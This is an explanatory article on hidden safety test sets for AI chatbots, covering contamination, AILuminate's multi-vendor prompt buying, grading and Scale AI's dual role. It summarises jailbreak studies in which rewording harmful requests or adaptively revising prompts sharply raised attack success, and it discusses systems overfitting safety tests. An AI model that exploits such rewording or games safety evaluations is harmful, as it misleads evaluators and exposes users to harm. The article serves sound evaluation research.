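# Hidden AI safety test sets from outside red teams, bounties and competitions

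## What a hidden safety test set is and why it is kept apart from training

A hidden safety test set is a collection of harmful requests and attacks that an evaluator withholds, before and after testing, from the developers whose AI systems it tests. Some testing programmes call these sets "sequestered". Evaluators keep them secret because a developer who has seen the test can get a good score for a system that does not behave safely.

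Developers train chatbots and similar products to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and often add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Any such protection is called a safeguard. The system under test is the complete product, including its filters. The evaluator sends it each test item, and a grader (a person or another AI model) judges whether the response violates the test's safety standard. The violation rate is the share of responses that violate the standard.

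Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 harmful requests until it refuses all of them. An evaluator then writes 1,000 new requests on the same subjects, and the model complies with 300. The violation rate is 0% on the training requests and 30% on the new ones. The 0% rate shows only that the training worked on the requests it used. If the new requests are a fair sample of their kind, the 30% rate is a usable estimate of how often the model would comply with other such requests, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

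Overfitting is improvement on particular test items without equal improvement on new ones. Contamination is any route by which test items, or close variants of them, influence the system being tested. It can happen without cheating, for example when the items are on a public website that the developer copied in full, or in a dataset the developer bought for another purpose.

Developers still need something to prepare with, so an evaluator may release a practice set of the same kind of items. The evaluator may also hold back a reserve set of finished items to replace exposed ones or to check whether items have been exposed. The custodian is the organisation that stores the hidden set and decides who may use it.

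Many test items come from red teams, which are people or programs paid or invited to make a system misbehave to expose its weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material the system reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. This rate means little without knowing whether an attempt was a single message or many tries at the same goal over an afternoon.

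### Why exposure distorts safety scores

A model can easily learn to refuse requests because they are worded like its training examples, rather than because their intent is harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that refusals in ten models depended heavily on wording. When they rephrased the requests in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, while keeping the same intent, the average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54%, counting each request as one attempt.

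AdvBench also has far fewer distinct items than its size suggests. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of its items were near-identical to another item at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data and therefore has some interest in finding flaws in free datasets, but anyone can check the duplicate count because AdvBench is public.

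Exposing a test set does more damage when several safeguards were trained on the same material. If the refusal training, the input filter and the output filter all used one public collection, each will score well on it. An evaluator who tests with that collection will conclude that the product has three good layers, even though all three may fail together on new requests.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The best filter on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B went from 56.2% to 49.7%, so the filters ranked quite differently on the new prompts.

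These gaps cannot prove contamination, as Young acknowledges. Young wrote the new prompts in a style expected to succeed, so they may simply be harder. The public set also had a larger share of harmless prompts, which a filter should let through. By the study's totals, it had about 500, against 10 in the new set. This difference accounts for most of the 26-point drop reported for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. It does not explain the large gap for Qwen3Guard, which handled harmful and harmless public prompts about equally well, so that gap is real, though its cause is uncertain.

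Training on one kind of harmful request can even make a model worse at handling another. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse in a psychologically informed way. On 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a separate public test, the model refused 17.0%, down from 59.0% before that training. It did well on requests like those in its training data, so a test drawn from the same distribution would have missed the drop.

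An evaluator without fresh test items mostly cannot make up for this by correcting for exposure afterwards, according to *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026). Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on test items that may have been in its training data can evaluate the model accurately if and only if the inputs that matter are concentrated on a small number of cases. Formally, for each number t, we look for a set of at most t inputs such that a random input falls outside it with probability at most a<sub>t</sub>. Evaluation works to the extent that a<sub>t</sub> gets small while t is still manageable. The inputs must be concentrated in this way because a model could be right on every item in the sample and wrong everywhere else, and its outputs on the sample would look the same as those of a model that is right everywhere.

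Talwar uses a transit agency's chatbot as an example of when a test can reuse training questions. Many users will ask the price of a monthly pass, so the evaluator should test that question even if it appeared a thousand times in training. Harmful requests seem different because an attacker who is refused can keep changing the wording, so there is no obvious substitute for new test items.

### Unseen items, separate sources, separate labels

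Keeping a test set secret ensures only that its items are unseen. Even a secret test can lose its independence because of where the items came from or who decided the right answers.

A hidden test can still resemble the training data if both come from the same source. Suppose a vendor's writers produce 2,000 requests from one set of instructions, and the vendor sells half to a developer for training and keeps the other half hidden as a test. Although nobody at the developer has seen the test, the model can score higher on it because its items share authors, subjects and phrasing with the training data.

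The usual check for contamination can show that a model has not seen the test prompts, but not how closely they are related to its training prompts. For example, *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for training models to refuse, reports that one training collection in its comparison overlaps with its attack tests in topic but not in exact prompt. Public safety sets commonly share sources because their makers borrow from each other. *PsychoSafe* found 37 of the 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test, in its own training data and removed them before testing. The overlap arose because both drew on public datasets. Golchin and Wetter list SORRY-Bench among several tests that grew out of AdvBench or HarmBench, another public set. A custodian who wants separate sources has to arrange for them at the start, for instance by buying from several vendors, as the safety benchmark AILuminate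 does.

Labels are the least visible of the three. A label records whether a request should be refused or whether a response was a violation. Suppose the same people, following the same guidelines, label a developer's training data and later grade the test. If the guidelines omit some kind of harm, the model learns to produce it and the graders pass it, so the test results show no violations.

High agreement among graders does not rule this out. Young reports very good agreement on the labels of the new prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But people with the same instructions will also agree on their shared errors, so independent labels have to come from different people, preferably people whom the developer's data supplier did not train.

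### What to hide and what to publish

When a test is secret, outsiders must take its results on trust. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose limiting this problem by keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching a response to the key, and the procedure that turns item scores into one number. The design is the construct, meaning the quality the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that the scores measure it.

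Their case for private content comes from economics. They treat testing as a game in which the evaluator first sets a test and the developer then adapts the model to it. If the developer knows the test exactly, adapting to it takes less effort than improving the model. A hidden test set that changes between runs makes the developer uncertain of the score, and in several of the economic models they review, this kind of uncertainty discourages gaming. In one, a developer who does not know how much each measure will count has to spread effort across all of them.

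Truong and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical models disagree about whether hiding a test helps. In other models, opacity makes the evaluator's judgments less accurate, and developers who pool their scores can work out the characteristics of a fixed hidden test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates 13 benchmarks under different publication rules. Making all the test sets private narrowed the gap between public scores and true ability unevenly, and widened it on three benchmarks in all ten runs that used language models. The private tests weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones, and the paper does not test whether any real benchmark behaves this way. Still, a hidden test can measure the wrong thing, which is a reason to make its design public.

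Truong and colleagues argue that without a public design, outsiders cannot tell whether a test measures what its name suggests, or whether its owner has shaped it to suit a paying client. Their division between public design and hidden content is unclear about scoring. They count the scoring rules as content to be hidden, but elsewhere list scoring criteria and methods among the things to publish. For a safety test, publishing them seems better. Readers cannot interpret a violation rate without knowing what counted as a violation, and a developer who learns the standard has learned only what it ought to be meeting anyway.

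The main objection to hidden tests is that researchers cannot openly discuss how a program behaved on specific examples. For this reason, *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2014 position paper, urged AI researchers never to use secret exams such as the SAT under a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders also cannot rerun a hidden test to replicate its results, look for mislabelled items, or check the custodian's claim that no developer had seen the items. Advocates of full openness would publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new items.

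Truong and colleagues reply that integrity and openness conflict only if the test has to be published or hidden as a whole. If the design is public, other researchers can examine the construct and the validity studies while the questions stay hidden. This answers part of the objection, because a second team can use the design to build a similar test and see whether it gives similar results. But nobody outside can check a particular score or find the questions that were graded wrongly. Truong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the private leaderboards of the data company Scale AI, whose success, they say, depends on whether open methods and oversight can substitute for direct reproduction.

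A practical compromise is to use one public test set and one private one. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, publishes its public tasks with the prompts, scoring scripts and metric definitions, so outsiders can fully reproduce the public score. It reports the private score separately and only as an aggregate, but outsiders still know how that score is calculated.

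### Two precedents: the SAT and NIST's face recognition tests

The SAT, the American college admissions exam, has for years kept its test questions secret while publishing how the exam is designed. College Board's *SAT Testing Rules* (2026) forbid students to copy or photograph questions, memorise them to write down later, or discuss them with others. College Board's *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) explains in more than 150 pages what each section measures, how many questions come from each domain, how the organisation develops them and what evidence supports the scores. It also includes sample questions that serve as a small practice set.

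SAT leaks cast some doubt on Truong and colleagues' view that leaks from human exams stay relatively contained because people have limited memories and rarely spread what they saw. A Reuters investigation found that Asian test-preparation companies collected questions from past SATs and drilled their clients on them, and that the questions later appeared on exams abroad (reported in THE Journal, *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas*, 2017). In August 2018, the College Board reportedly reused a test from Asia whose questions and answers had already circulated online (Gewertz, *Was the SAT Leaked?*, 2018).

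The digital SAT was supposed to make cheating harder by giving each student a different selection of questions. But The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026) describes what appear to be recent digital questions posted on social media and other websites. Students don't need good memories if a business collects the questions for them, and the collection is valuable because questions are reused.

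The other precedent is closer to AI testing because it also tests software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has evaluated face recognition software since 1999. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* defines sequestered data as data that researchers and developers had not previously seen. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), the images include mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border kiosks, none of them publicly available, so they come from different sources than the usual public training sets. Labels are also less of a worry than in a safety test, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, while whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgment.

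Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers may not take part anonymously, and NIST publishes every completed result with the developer's name. Each score reveals a little about the hidden test data. Developers may submit software only once every four months, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) that this limits how fast developers can tune to the test data and saves computing time.

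Running the test on NIST's own machines protects the images most. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) requires developers to hand over compiled software for NIST to run. The software may not write to any outside file or server, and it must give the same output for the same input regardless of what it processed before, so it cannot learn from the test. Grother and colleagues warn that if NIST catches a program trying to contact a server, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports.

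Owners of leading AI models seldom hand them over to evaluators. Instead, an evaluator has to send the full text of every question to the owner's computers through the owner's interface. Truong and colleagues stress that each call lets the owner log and store the question, which could then slip into later training data, perhaps without anyone intending it. After one run, the owner can keep an exact copy of the whole test.

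Some test makers label their unpublished test sets according to whether outsiders could have seen them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report of a competition in abstract reasoning, describes two unpublished sets of 100 tasks each. It calls one "private" and the other "semi-private", because the organisers have sent the second set to commercial APIs and so risked leaking it. By that standard, a safety test set is fully hidden from a model's owner only until it is first used on that model, unless contracts or technical barriers stop the owner from keeping the questions.

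## Buying test prompts from several independent vendors

If an evaluator buys every test prompt from one company, the prompts will favour certain subjects and turns of phrase, and a system may happen to be good or bad at those. Buying from several companies makes the result depend less on any one of them. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities that makes AI benchmarks, did this for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons bought the prompts for version 1.0.

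### How MLCommons chose its suppliers

MLCommons began its search with a public call, the *AI Safety Prompt Generation Expression of Interest*, which closed on 19 July 2024 and required finished work by 1 October. Organisations could offer either a pilot of about 200 prompts on a single hazard or full coverage, with about 50,000 prompts in each of English, French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi. Applicants filled in a form instead of writing a formal proposal, and MLCommons used the forms to decide whom to call.

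MLCommons had more than 25 candidates, including organisations it already knew, and invited six to submit full proposals and be interviewed. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on organisational strength and communication, strength of the proposal, previous work and expertise, method, and cost. Another member managed the process but gave no scores. After a second round of interviews, MLCommons chose three core suppliers, which provided roughly equal numbers of prompts.

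None of the five criteria covers whether a candidate also works for the developers whose systems the prompts will test. MLCommons may have screened for this separately, since its call refers to disqualifications. It also addressed part of the problem by contractually forbidding vendors to license the data to several parties, but vendors keep their writers, writing instructions and methods.

### What the suppliers had to write

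Each supplier had to spread its prompts evenly over 12 hazards. Five involve physical harm: indiscriminate weapons (such as chemical or nuclear ones), suicide and self-harm, child sexual exploitation, violent crimes, and sex-related crimes. Another five are hate, defamation, nonviolent crimes, and breaches of privacy or of intellectual property. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice (on elections, money, health or law), are hazardous only in some contexts. The published sets represent two types of user, each either malicious or vulnerable. The "naive" user asks for hazardous material directly, while the "knowledgeable" user understands the basics of AI safety measures and tries to get round them.

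All prompts had to be novel. Suppliers could write variants of a new prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. They then had to hand over the template and explain it. Each prompt came with metadata on the type of user, the original language, the source of the text or translation, and whether a language model had generated or translated any part of it. MLCommons owns the prompts and metadata and may publish them.

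MLCommons relied a good deal on its suppliers' word that the prompts were new. According to a checklist in the paper's appendix, it avoided publicly available sources but did not search the web for the prompts it received. A search would have missed paraphrases, but it is an easy way to catch copied text.

The data company Toloka, one of the suppliers, describes its work in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. It had six weeks to deliver 12,000 English prompts, which it also translated into French. Toloka and a team of experts first prepared 200 example prompts. The company then divided the 12 hazards into 375 subcategories and combined these with types of user, scenarios and ways of framing a request. Language models used the combinations and the 200 examples to generate prompts, which trained experts accepted, improved or rejected.

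MLCommons' descriptions call the prompts "human-created", which overstates the human role if people mostly checked a model's output. This could affect scores, because a model may do better on prompts that it or a closely related model wrote. Ghosh and colleagues' checklist includes this risk. One remedy it lists is to compare those models' results with other models' results and drop the generated prompts if they give an unfair advantage. The metadata on language model use would at least make that comparison possible.

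### One pool, two sets and four tests

MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts from the suppliers' work, a practice set and a hidden official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Because the split was random, a system that has seen neither set should score about the same on both, and a clear gap suggests overfitting. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and monitor for signs of overfitting.

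According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers generated more than twice as many prompts as one test required. If the other two core suppliers each delivered as many English prompts as Toloka, the pool held about 36,000, leaving up to 12,000 for reserves and rejects.

A drawback of random drawing is that the two sets share authors and possibly templates. If a supplier wrote five variants of one prompt and all five ended up in the two sets, the chance that they all landed in the same set is only one in 16, unless someone deliberately kept them together. So although the official prompts are unseen, they do not come from a separate source in the sense of the previous section. A developer who trained on the practice set, which MLCommons asks developers not to do, would be training on prompts closely related to the official ones.

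Developers can use the prompts in four ways, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out:

| Test | Prompts | Licence for the prompts | Grader | Publishable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Creative Commons (CC BY 4.0) | Open model, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own | Open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own | MLCommons' private grader | No |
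| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

Sources differ on how much of the practice set is public. Ghosh and colleagues state that a tenth of it is openly available and the rest is available on request. Several later web pages, including MLCommons' main benchmark page, instead refer to "12,000 public practice prompts". The licences fit the paper better, because only the 1,200 demo prompts have an open licence. "Public" on the later pages probably means that developers can get the prompts if they ask and accept the terms.

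A more worrying inconsistency is that the page for technical users describes the demo as a 10% random sample of the official test, which would mean that MLCommons had published a tenth of its hidden set. This is very likely a mistake, since the paper and the FAQ both describe the demo as a sample of the practice set. But outsiders can't confirm this by comparing the demo with the official test, because the official prompts are secret.

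### From violation rates to grades

In an official test, MLCommons sends the system all 12,000 prompts, one at a time, and a group of language models judges each response. The system's score S is its violation rate as a percentage. For most grades, what counts is the ratio of S to the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S<sub>ref</sub>

MLCommons sets the reference using "accessible" models, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores. A system earns Very Good if the ratio of its violation rate to the reference is 0.5 or less, Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair if it is from 1.5 up to 3, and Poor if it is 3 or more. Excellent requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, regardless of the reference.

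Suppose the two best accessible models have violation rates of 1.6% and 2.0%, so the reference is 2.0%. Out of 12,000 responses, a system would get Excellent with no more than 12 violating responses, Very Good with 13 to 120 (up to 1.0%), Good with 121 to 359, Fair with 360 to 719, and Poor with 720 or more.

These grades can change while the system stays the same. A system with a 1.8% violation rate is Good against a reference of 2.0%, but becomes Fair if better small models bring the reference down to 1.0%. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and want it to raise expectations over time. Still, a buyer who sees "Good" learns only how the product compares with a couple of small open models, and needs the violation rate to know how often it fails.

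MLCommons tuned the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. This does limited damage to most grades, because the same mistakes inflate the reference score, but nothing offsets them for the Excellent grade. If the graders wrongly flagged two responses in every thousand, a perfectly safe system would score 0.2% and miss Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and warn that the resulting error band can span several grades.

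AILuminate measures only hazardous behaviour, so a chatbot that refused everything would do well despite being useless. MLCommons acknowledges this but believes such systems are outliers.

Each hazard also has its own grade, based on only 1,000 prompts, so an Excellent grade allows only one violating response. The calculation assumes that a violating response belongs to the same hazard as its prompt, so when a prompt about defamation leads a model to help with a fraud, the failure lowers the defamation grade.

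### Checking what the vendors delivered

MLCommons assessed the prompts for diversity of meaning, realism, coverage of the hazards and validity outside the test. For realism, 15 volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts across the four languages, and all suppliers generally passed, according to the paper. That is at most 750 prompts, or about five per combination if they were spread evenly over three suppliers, 12 hazards and four languages. A sample this size is enough to notice consistently poor work from a supplier, but not a weakness limited to one hazard in one language.

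The paper also compares the vendors' prompts by meaning. A small language model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings. An algorithm then used these numbers to sort the prompts into 13 clusters, and GPT-4 labelled the clusters. The paper shows the result as a map with each vendor's prompts marked. Such a map can show that a vendor neglected a subject, but not whether systems fail more often on one vendor's prompts than on another's. The paper gives no violation rates by vendor.

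Apart from coverage, those rates would be the main benefit of having several vendors. With equal shares, each core supplier provides about 4,000 official prompts. Suppose a system violates the standard on 2% of the prompts from two suppliers and 9% of those from the third. Its overall rate would be 4.3%, which hides a difference far too large to be sampling error. If other systems also do worse on the third supplier's prompts, those prompts are probably harder. If only this system does, it may handle that supplier's style poorly, or it may have been trained on material similar to the other two suppliers' prompts.

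### Hindi prompts from a different kind of source

The closest thing to a comparison of vendors' content involves Hindi prompts. MLCommons let its core suppliers build the French, Hindi and Chinese sets with machine translation and human revision. It knew that this approach, together with a lay understanding of Indian culture, had limitations, so it commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds datasets and tools against online harms, to produce 2,000 Hindi prompts on two hazards, hate and sex-related crimes.

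Tattle worked differently from Toloka. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) studied the project from within in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, and Chandhiramowuli helped define the two hazards. They count 23 contributors, who used Hindi in daily life and worked in fields such as social work, journalism, fact-checking and psychology. Many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. In six online workshops, they discussed the harms and wrote prompts in small groups, building on one another's ideas.

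According to Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), experts wrote 852 of the prompts (42%) themselves. Tattle's staff produced most of the rest from stereotypes and templates, many of which the experts had suggested, and language models helped with about 100. Even so, the workshops produced material that a writer with a list of categories would probably have missed, such as some little-known forms of caste-based sexual violence that came up only after long discussion.

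The findings of the comparison with the core suppliers are in Tattle's own report, although Ghosh and colleagues cite *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025), whose stated goal is to suggest which Indian languages suit future benchmarks. MLCommons had given Tattle a sample of Hindi prompts from another vendor, and Tattle judged that the hate prompts were clearly translated from American English. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. The most common targets in Tattle's own hate prompts were religious groups, women, LGBTQIA+ people and castes.

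The other vendor's prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant. They described acts that could also occur in India, but they left out a range of local practices, settings and relationships. Tattle found the language too formal in the prompts for both hazards.

Tattle, which made the rival set, based this on reading a sample and gives no figures. It also didn't test whether models fail more often on its prompts. The point about targets is still plausible, and it matters for a safety score because a model could refuse every translated insult about American minorities, still produce abuse about caste, and score well on a Hindi test made by translation.

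Such work is hard to scale. Tattle needed about two months for 2,000 prompts on two hazards, while Toloka covered all 12 hazards with 12,000 English prompts in six weeks. Tattle also reports that the workshops were emotionally taxing for contributors, and it offered them psychological support. A buyer might reasonably use large suppliers for breadth and specialists for subjects where translation is likely to fail.

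### What vendors share when they share a specification

Tattle's experts had knowledge that the core suppliers lacked, but they were writing for MLCommons' standard, which in places did not fit what they knew. The standard permits responses that give information about sex-related crimes, but the experts pointed out that disclosing some facts, such as a victim's identity, is illegal in India. Tattle added prompts asking for such facts, but a grader who follows the standard literally may have to pass responses that disclose them.

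They also noticed that chatbots sometimes answered prompts about self-harm or domestic violence by suggesting support services in other countries. Such an answer is of little use to someone in India, but it doesn't break any rule in the standard. Hiring a fourth or fifth vendor would not get it recorded as a failure, because only violations of the standard count as failures.

MLCommons mentions its use of several outside vendors when it answers the charge that AI developers' employees help build the benchmark. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people have taken part in the working group, along with Toloka. Using separate vendors makes it less likely that one writer's connections will favour one developer. But the working group chose the hazards, so any hazard it overlooked would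 be missing from every vendor's prompts.

Three suppliers given the same list of hazards and types of user will tend to produce prompts that are similar in wording as well as subject, even if none of them sees the others' work. MLCommons (2026) has since written that its use of contracted suppliers concentrated expertise in a few organisations and limited the pace and diversity of prompts, and it is opening the work to other contributors.

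### Estimating how many failures nobody found

The overlap between two vendors' results can give some idea of how much both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose vendor A's prompts expose 120 distinct failures in a system and vendor B's expose 100, with 40 in common. A has then found 40% of B's failures. If B's failures are a fair sample of all those in the system, A has found about 40% of the total as well, and the total is about 120 / 0.4 = 300. In general, with n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> failures from the two vendors and m in common,

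N ≈ n<sub>A</sub> × n<sub>B</sub> / m

Together the vendors have found 120 + 100 − 40 = 180 failures, so about 120 of the estimated 300 remain to be found. Because the counts are small, chance alone gives the estimated total a range of roughly 240 to 350.

Now suppose both vendors took their ideas from the same public sources and have 80 failures in common. The estimate falls to 120 × 100 / 80 = 150, so the 140 distinct failures they found seem to be 93% of the total. But the shared sources don't change how many failures the system has. If it has 300, the vendors have found fewer than half, and an evaluator who trusts the estimate will stop looking far too early.

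The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find a failure that A found than one that A missed. Vendors can break this assumption without copying each other, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 easy failures, which each vendor has an 80% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, which each vendor has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each vendor finds 80 easy and 40 hard failures, 120 in all. They will have about 64 easy and 8 hard ones in common, so the formula gives 120 × 120 / 72 = 200, a third below the true total of 300.

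The estimate will instead be too high if two vendors divide the subjects between them, because they will have few failures in common. AILuminate's core suppliers all covered every hazard, so too much overlap is the greater risk for a set like this, and it would be sensible to treat the estimate as a minimum.

The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when two prompts have exposed the same failure, and should fix it before seeing the results, because a looser rule increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate covers only failures that the vendors had some chance of finding. AILuminate's suppliers wrote single prompts, so they could not have found a failure that appears only in the tenth message of a conversation.

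### Where AILuminate's prompts stop

MLCommons acknowledges such gaps. AILuminate does not test long conversations, and its prompts are artificial because real ones from malicious or vulnerable users would be almost impossible to obtain without violating privacy. Its team was international but wrote the prompts and grading guidelines in American English and in line with US norms, without a public comment period. In the specialised advice category, the graders check whether a response gives advice without a suitable disclaimer but not whether the advice is correct, so dangerous medical advice can pass if it tells the user to consult a doctor.

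The most serious omission from the two types of user is the expert attacker, who studies a particular system and adjusts to its responses. Ghosh and colleagues expect that such an attacker would get a substantially higher violation rate. A pilot study for MLCommons by the French company PRISM Eval gives an idea of the difference. Its program automatically revised prompts based on the target's responses, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

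PRISM Eval also found that techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others. This is a problem for any test that sends every system the same prompts, no matter how many vendors wrote them. MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark that focuses on open-weight models, which its report does not name. An AILuminate grade is therefore best read as a measure of how a chatbot handles ordinary malicious or vulnerable users who send a single message.

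## When one supplier sells both safety training data and safety tests

Some companies sell developers data for safety training and also write the tests used to check whether the training worked. Even if nobody leaks a prompt, such a test can overstate how safe the model is, because it may resemble the supplier's training data.

The simplest form of overlap is resale, where the supplier sells the same item to a training client and an evaluator. Anyone who holds both collections can find the duplicates by searching for matching text.

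Reused seeds are harder to detect. A seed is an existing prompt from which writers or programs make new ones. A supplier with 300 seeds might turn each into ten variants for a client's training data and ten more for a test. The two sets would share no prompts, but the 3,000 test items would contain only 300 ideas, and the model would have been trained on all of them. A search for similar text catches close variants but can miss those that a rewriting tool has changed heavily.

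Writers who work together also develop shared habits, such as favourite scenarios and a usual length and tone. A model trained on thousands of a team's prompts can learn these habits, which may carry over even to test prompts that the team writes from scratch a year later, with no common seed and a quite different appearance. The only sign is that the model tends to fail less often on this team's prompts than on equally hard ones from elsewhere, because there are no matching pairs to find.

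A shared labelling guide does a different kind of damage, since any harm that it omits goes uncounted however new the test prompts are.

### Seeds in the public safety sets

Public test sets show how widely seeds can be reused, since anyone can compare them. The first section described near-identical items in AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, also found that more than 11% of the set is almost exact copies, at a similarity threshold of 0.99. HarmBench is much less repetitive. Even at a looser threshold of 0.85, only 16% of its items are duplicates, compared with 3.5% in a mathematics sample of the same size.

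Duplicates make a test smaller than it looks. Suppose 500 items consist of 100 groups of five variants, and a model treats all the variants in a group alike. If the model fails on 10% of the items, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, but an evaluator who treats the items as independent will report less than three.

Other researchers then used AdvBench and HarmBench as seeds for new tests. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench among the main tests derived from them, and count over 5,700 papers that cite at least one of the six. A developer who trains on one of these sets and tests on another may therefore be using test items related to the training data. The duplicate counts don't measure how often this happens, because they compare items only within each set.

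Golchin and Wetter also report evidence that the overt wording typical of public sets similarly affects developers' internal safety tests and training methods. Commercial suppliers may be more careful than the makers of free datasets, but outsiders cannot count the duplicates in a supplier's private prompts.

### What shared ancestry does to a score

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 items, and 400 of them share ancestry with a developer's training data. The developer's system fails on 1% of those 400 and on 10% of the other 600, which makes 4 + 60 = 64 failures. The measured violation rate is 6.4%, although the system fails on 10% of requests unrelated to its training. In general, if a share s of the items is related to the training data, and the system fails at rate r on those and at rate n on the rest,

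measured rate = s × r + (1 − s) × n

The error can also reverse a ranking. A competing system trained on data bought from another supplier that fails 8% of all items will rank below the first system, even though it handles unfamiliar requests better.

An evaluator who knows which items are related can report the two rates separately. If the evaluator knows only some of them, the "unrelated" rate will still be distorted. For example, if the records identify only 200 of the 400 related items, the other 200 will be counted as unrelated. That group will then have 800 items and 62 failures, a rate of 7.75%.

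A gap between the two groups does not prove that familiarity caused it, since the related items may be easier. Running the same items on a system whose developer never bought from the supplier can help check this. If that system fails on 6% of the related items and 10% of the others, difficulty probably accounts for about four of the nine percentage points in the first system's gap, leaving five for familiarity. This assumes that the items are equally hard for both systems, so comparing with several systems would be better.

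### Scale AI as data supplier and examiner

Scale AI sells training data and also ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. Its marketing presents the two as one service. Scale AI's *Generative AI Data Engine* offers expert-made datasets for training advanced models, together with evaluation and "targeted red-teaming", and its *Data Engine* calls the combination a "One-Stop-Shop For Building AI". Scale AI offers evaluation customers private test sets, libraries of tactics and harms, and custom tests that enable "precise improvements via new training data". A client can therefore pay Scale both to find a weakness and to supply the data to correct it.

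This is a sensible service for a developer. It also shows that the same company keeps harm libraries, employs red teams and supplies training data, but it does not show that the prompts behind the public leaderboards came from the same libraries or writers as any client's data.

Scale launched the leaderboards in May 2024, covering coding, mathematics, instruction following and several languages. According to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model normally qualifies only if its developer has not already had a model tested on the same prompts. Scale may make an exception for a major launch, but then greys out the entry and notes the risk of overfitting. The rule addresses developers keeping a copy of the prompts after a test. It doesn't cover training data they bought beforehand, so a developer could satisfy it after training on thousands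 of prompts by the same writers.

SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) reported that OpenAI was a Scale customer at the time and that its models came first in three of the four subjects. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because OpenAI's models were also among the strongest on other tests.

The clearest case involving safety is a leaderboard that Scale AI retired in January 2025. Scale's *Adversarial Robustness* describes how ten full-time red teamers wrote 1,000 prompts and then judged the responses themselves. Scale took some care to be fair. The team wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting a particular model, and a colleague who had neither written prompts nor seen responses made the selection.

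But the red team had practised mainly on three models, Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale acknowledged that "these models may have exposure to past attacks in their training data", which could have improved their defences. It did not say whether the developers might have bought the attacks or only kept the red team's chats. It also noted that this practice might have made the team's attacks on these models more effective.

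The results can't show which effect was larger. The number of seriously harmful responses to the 1,000 prompts ranged from 8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 67 for GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus gave 13 and GPT-4 Turbo gave 20. These middling scores could mean that neither effect mattered or that the two cancelled out.

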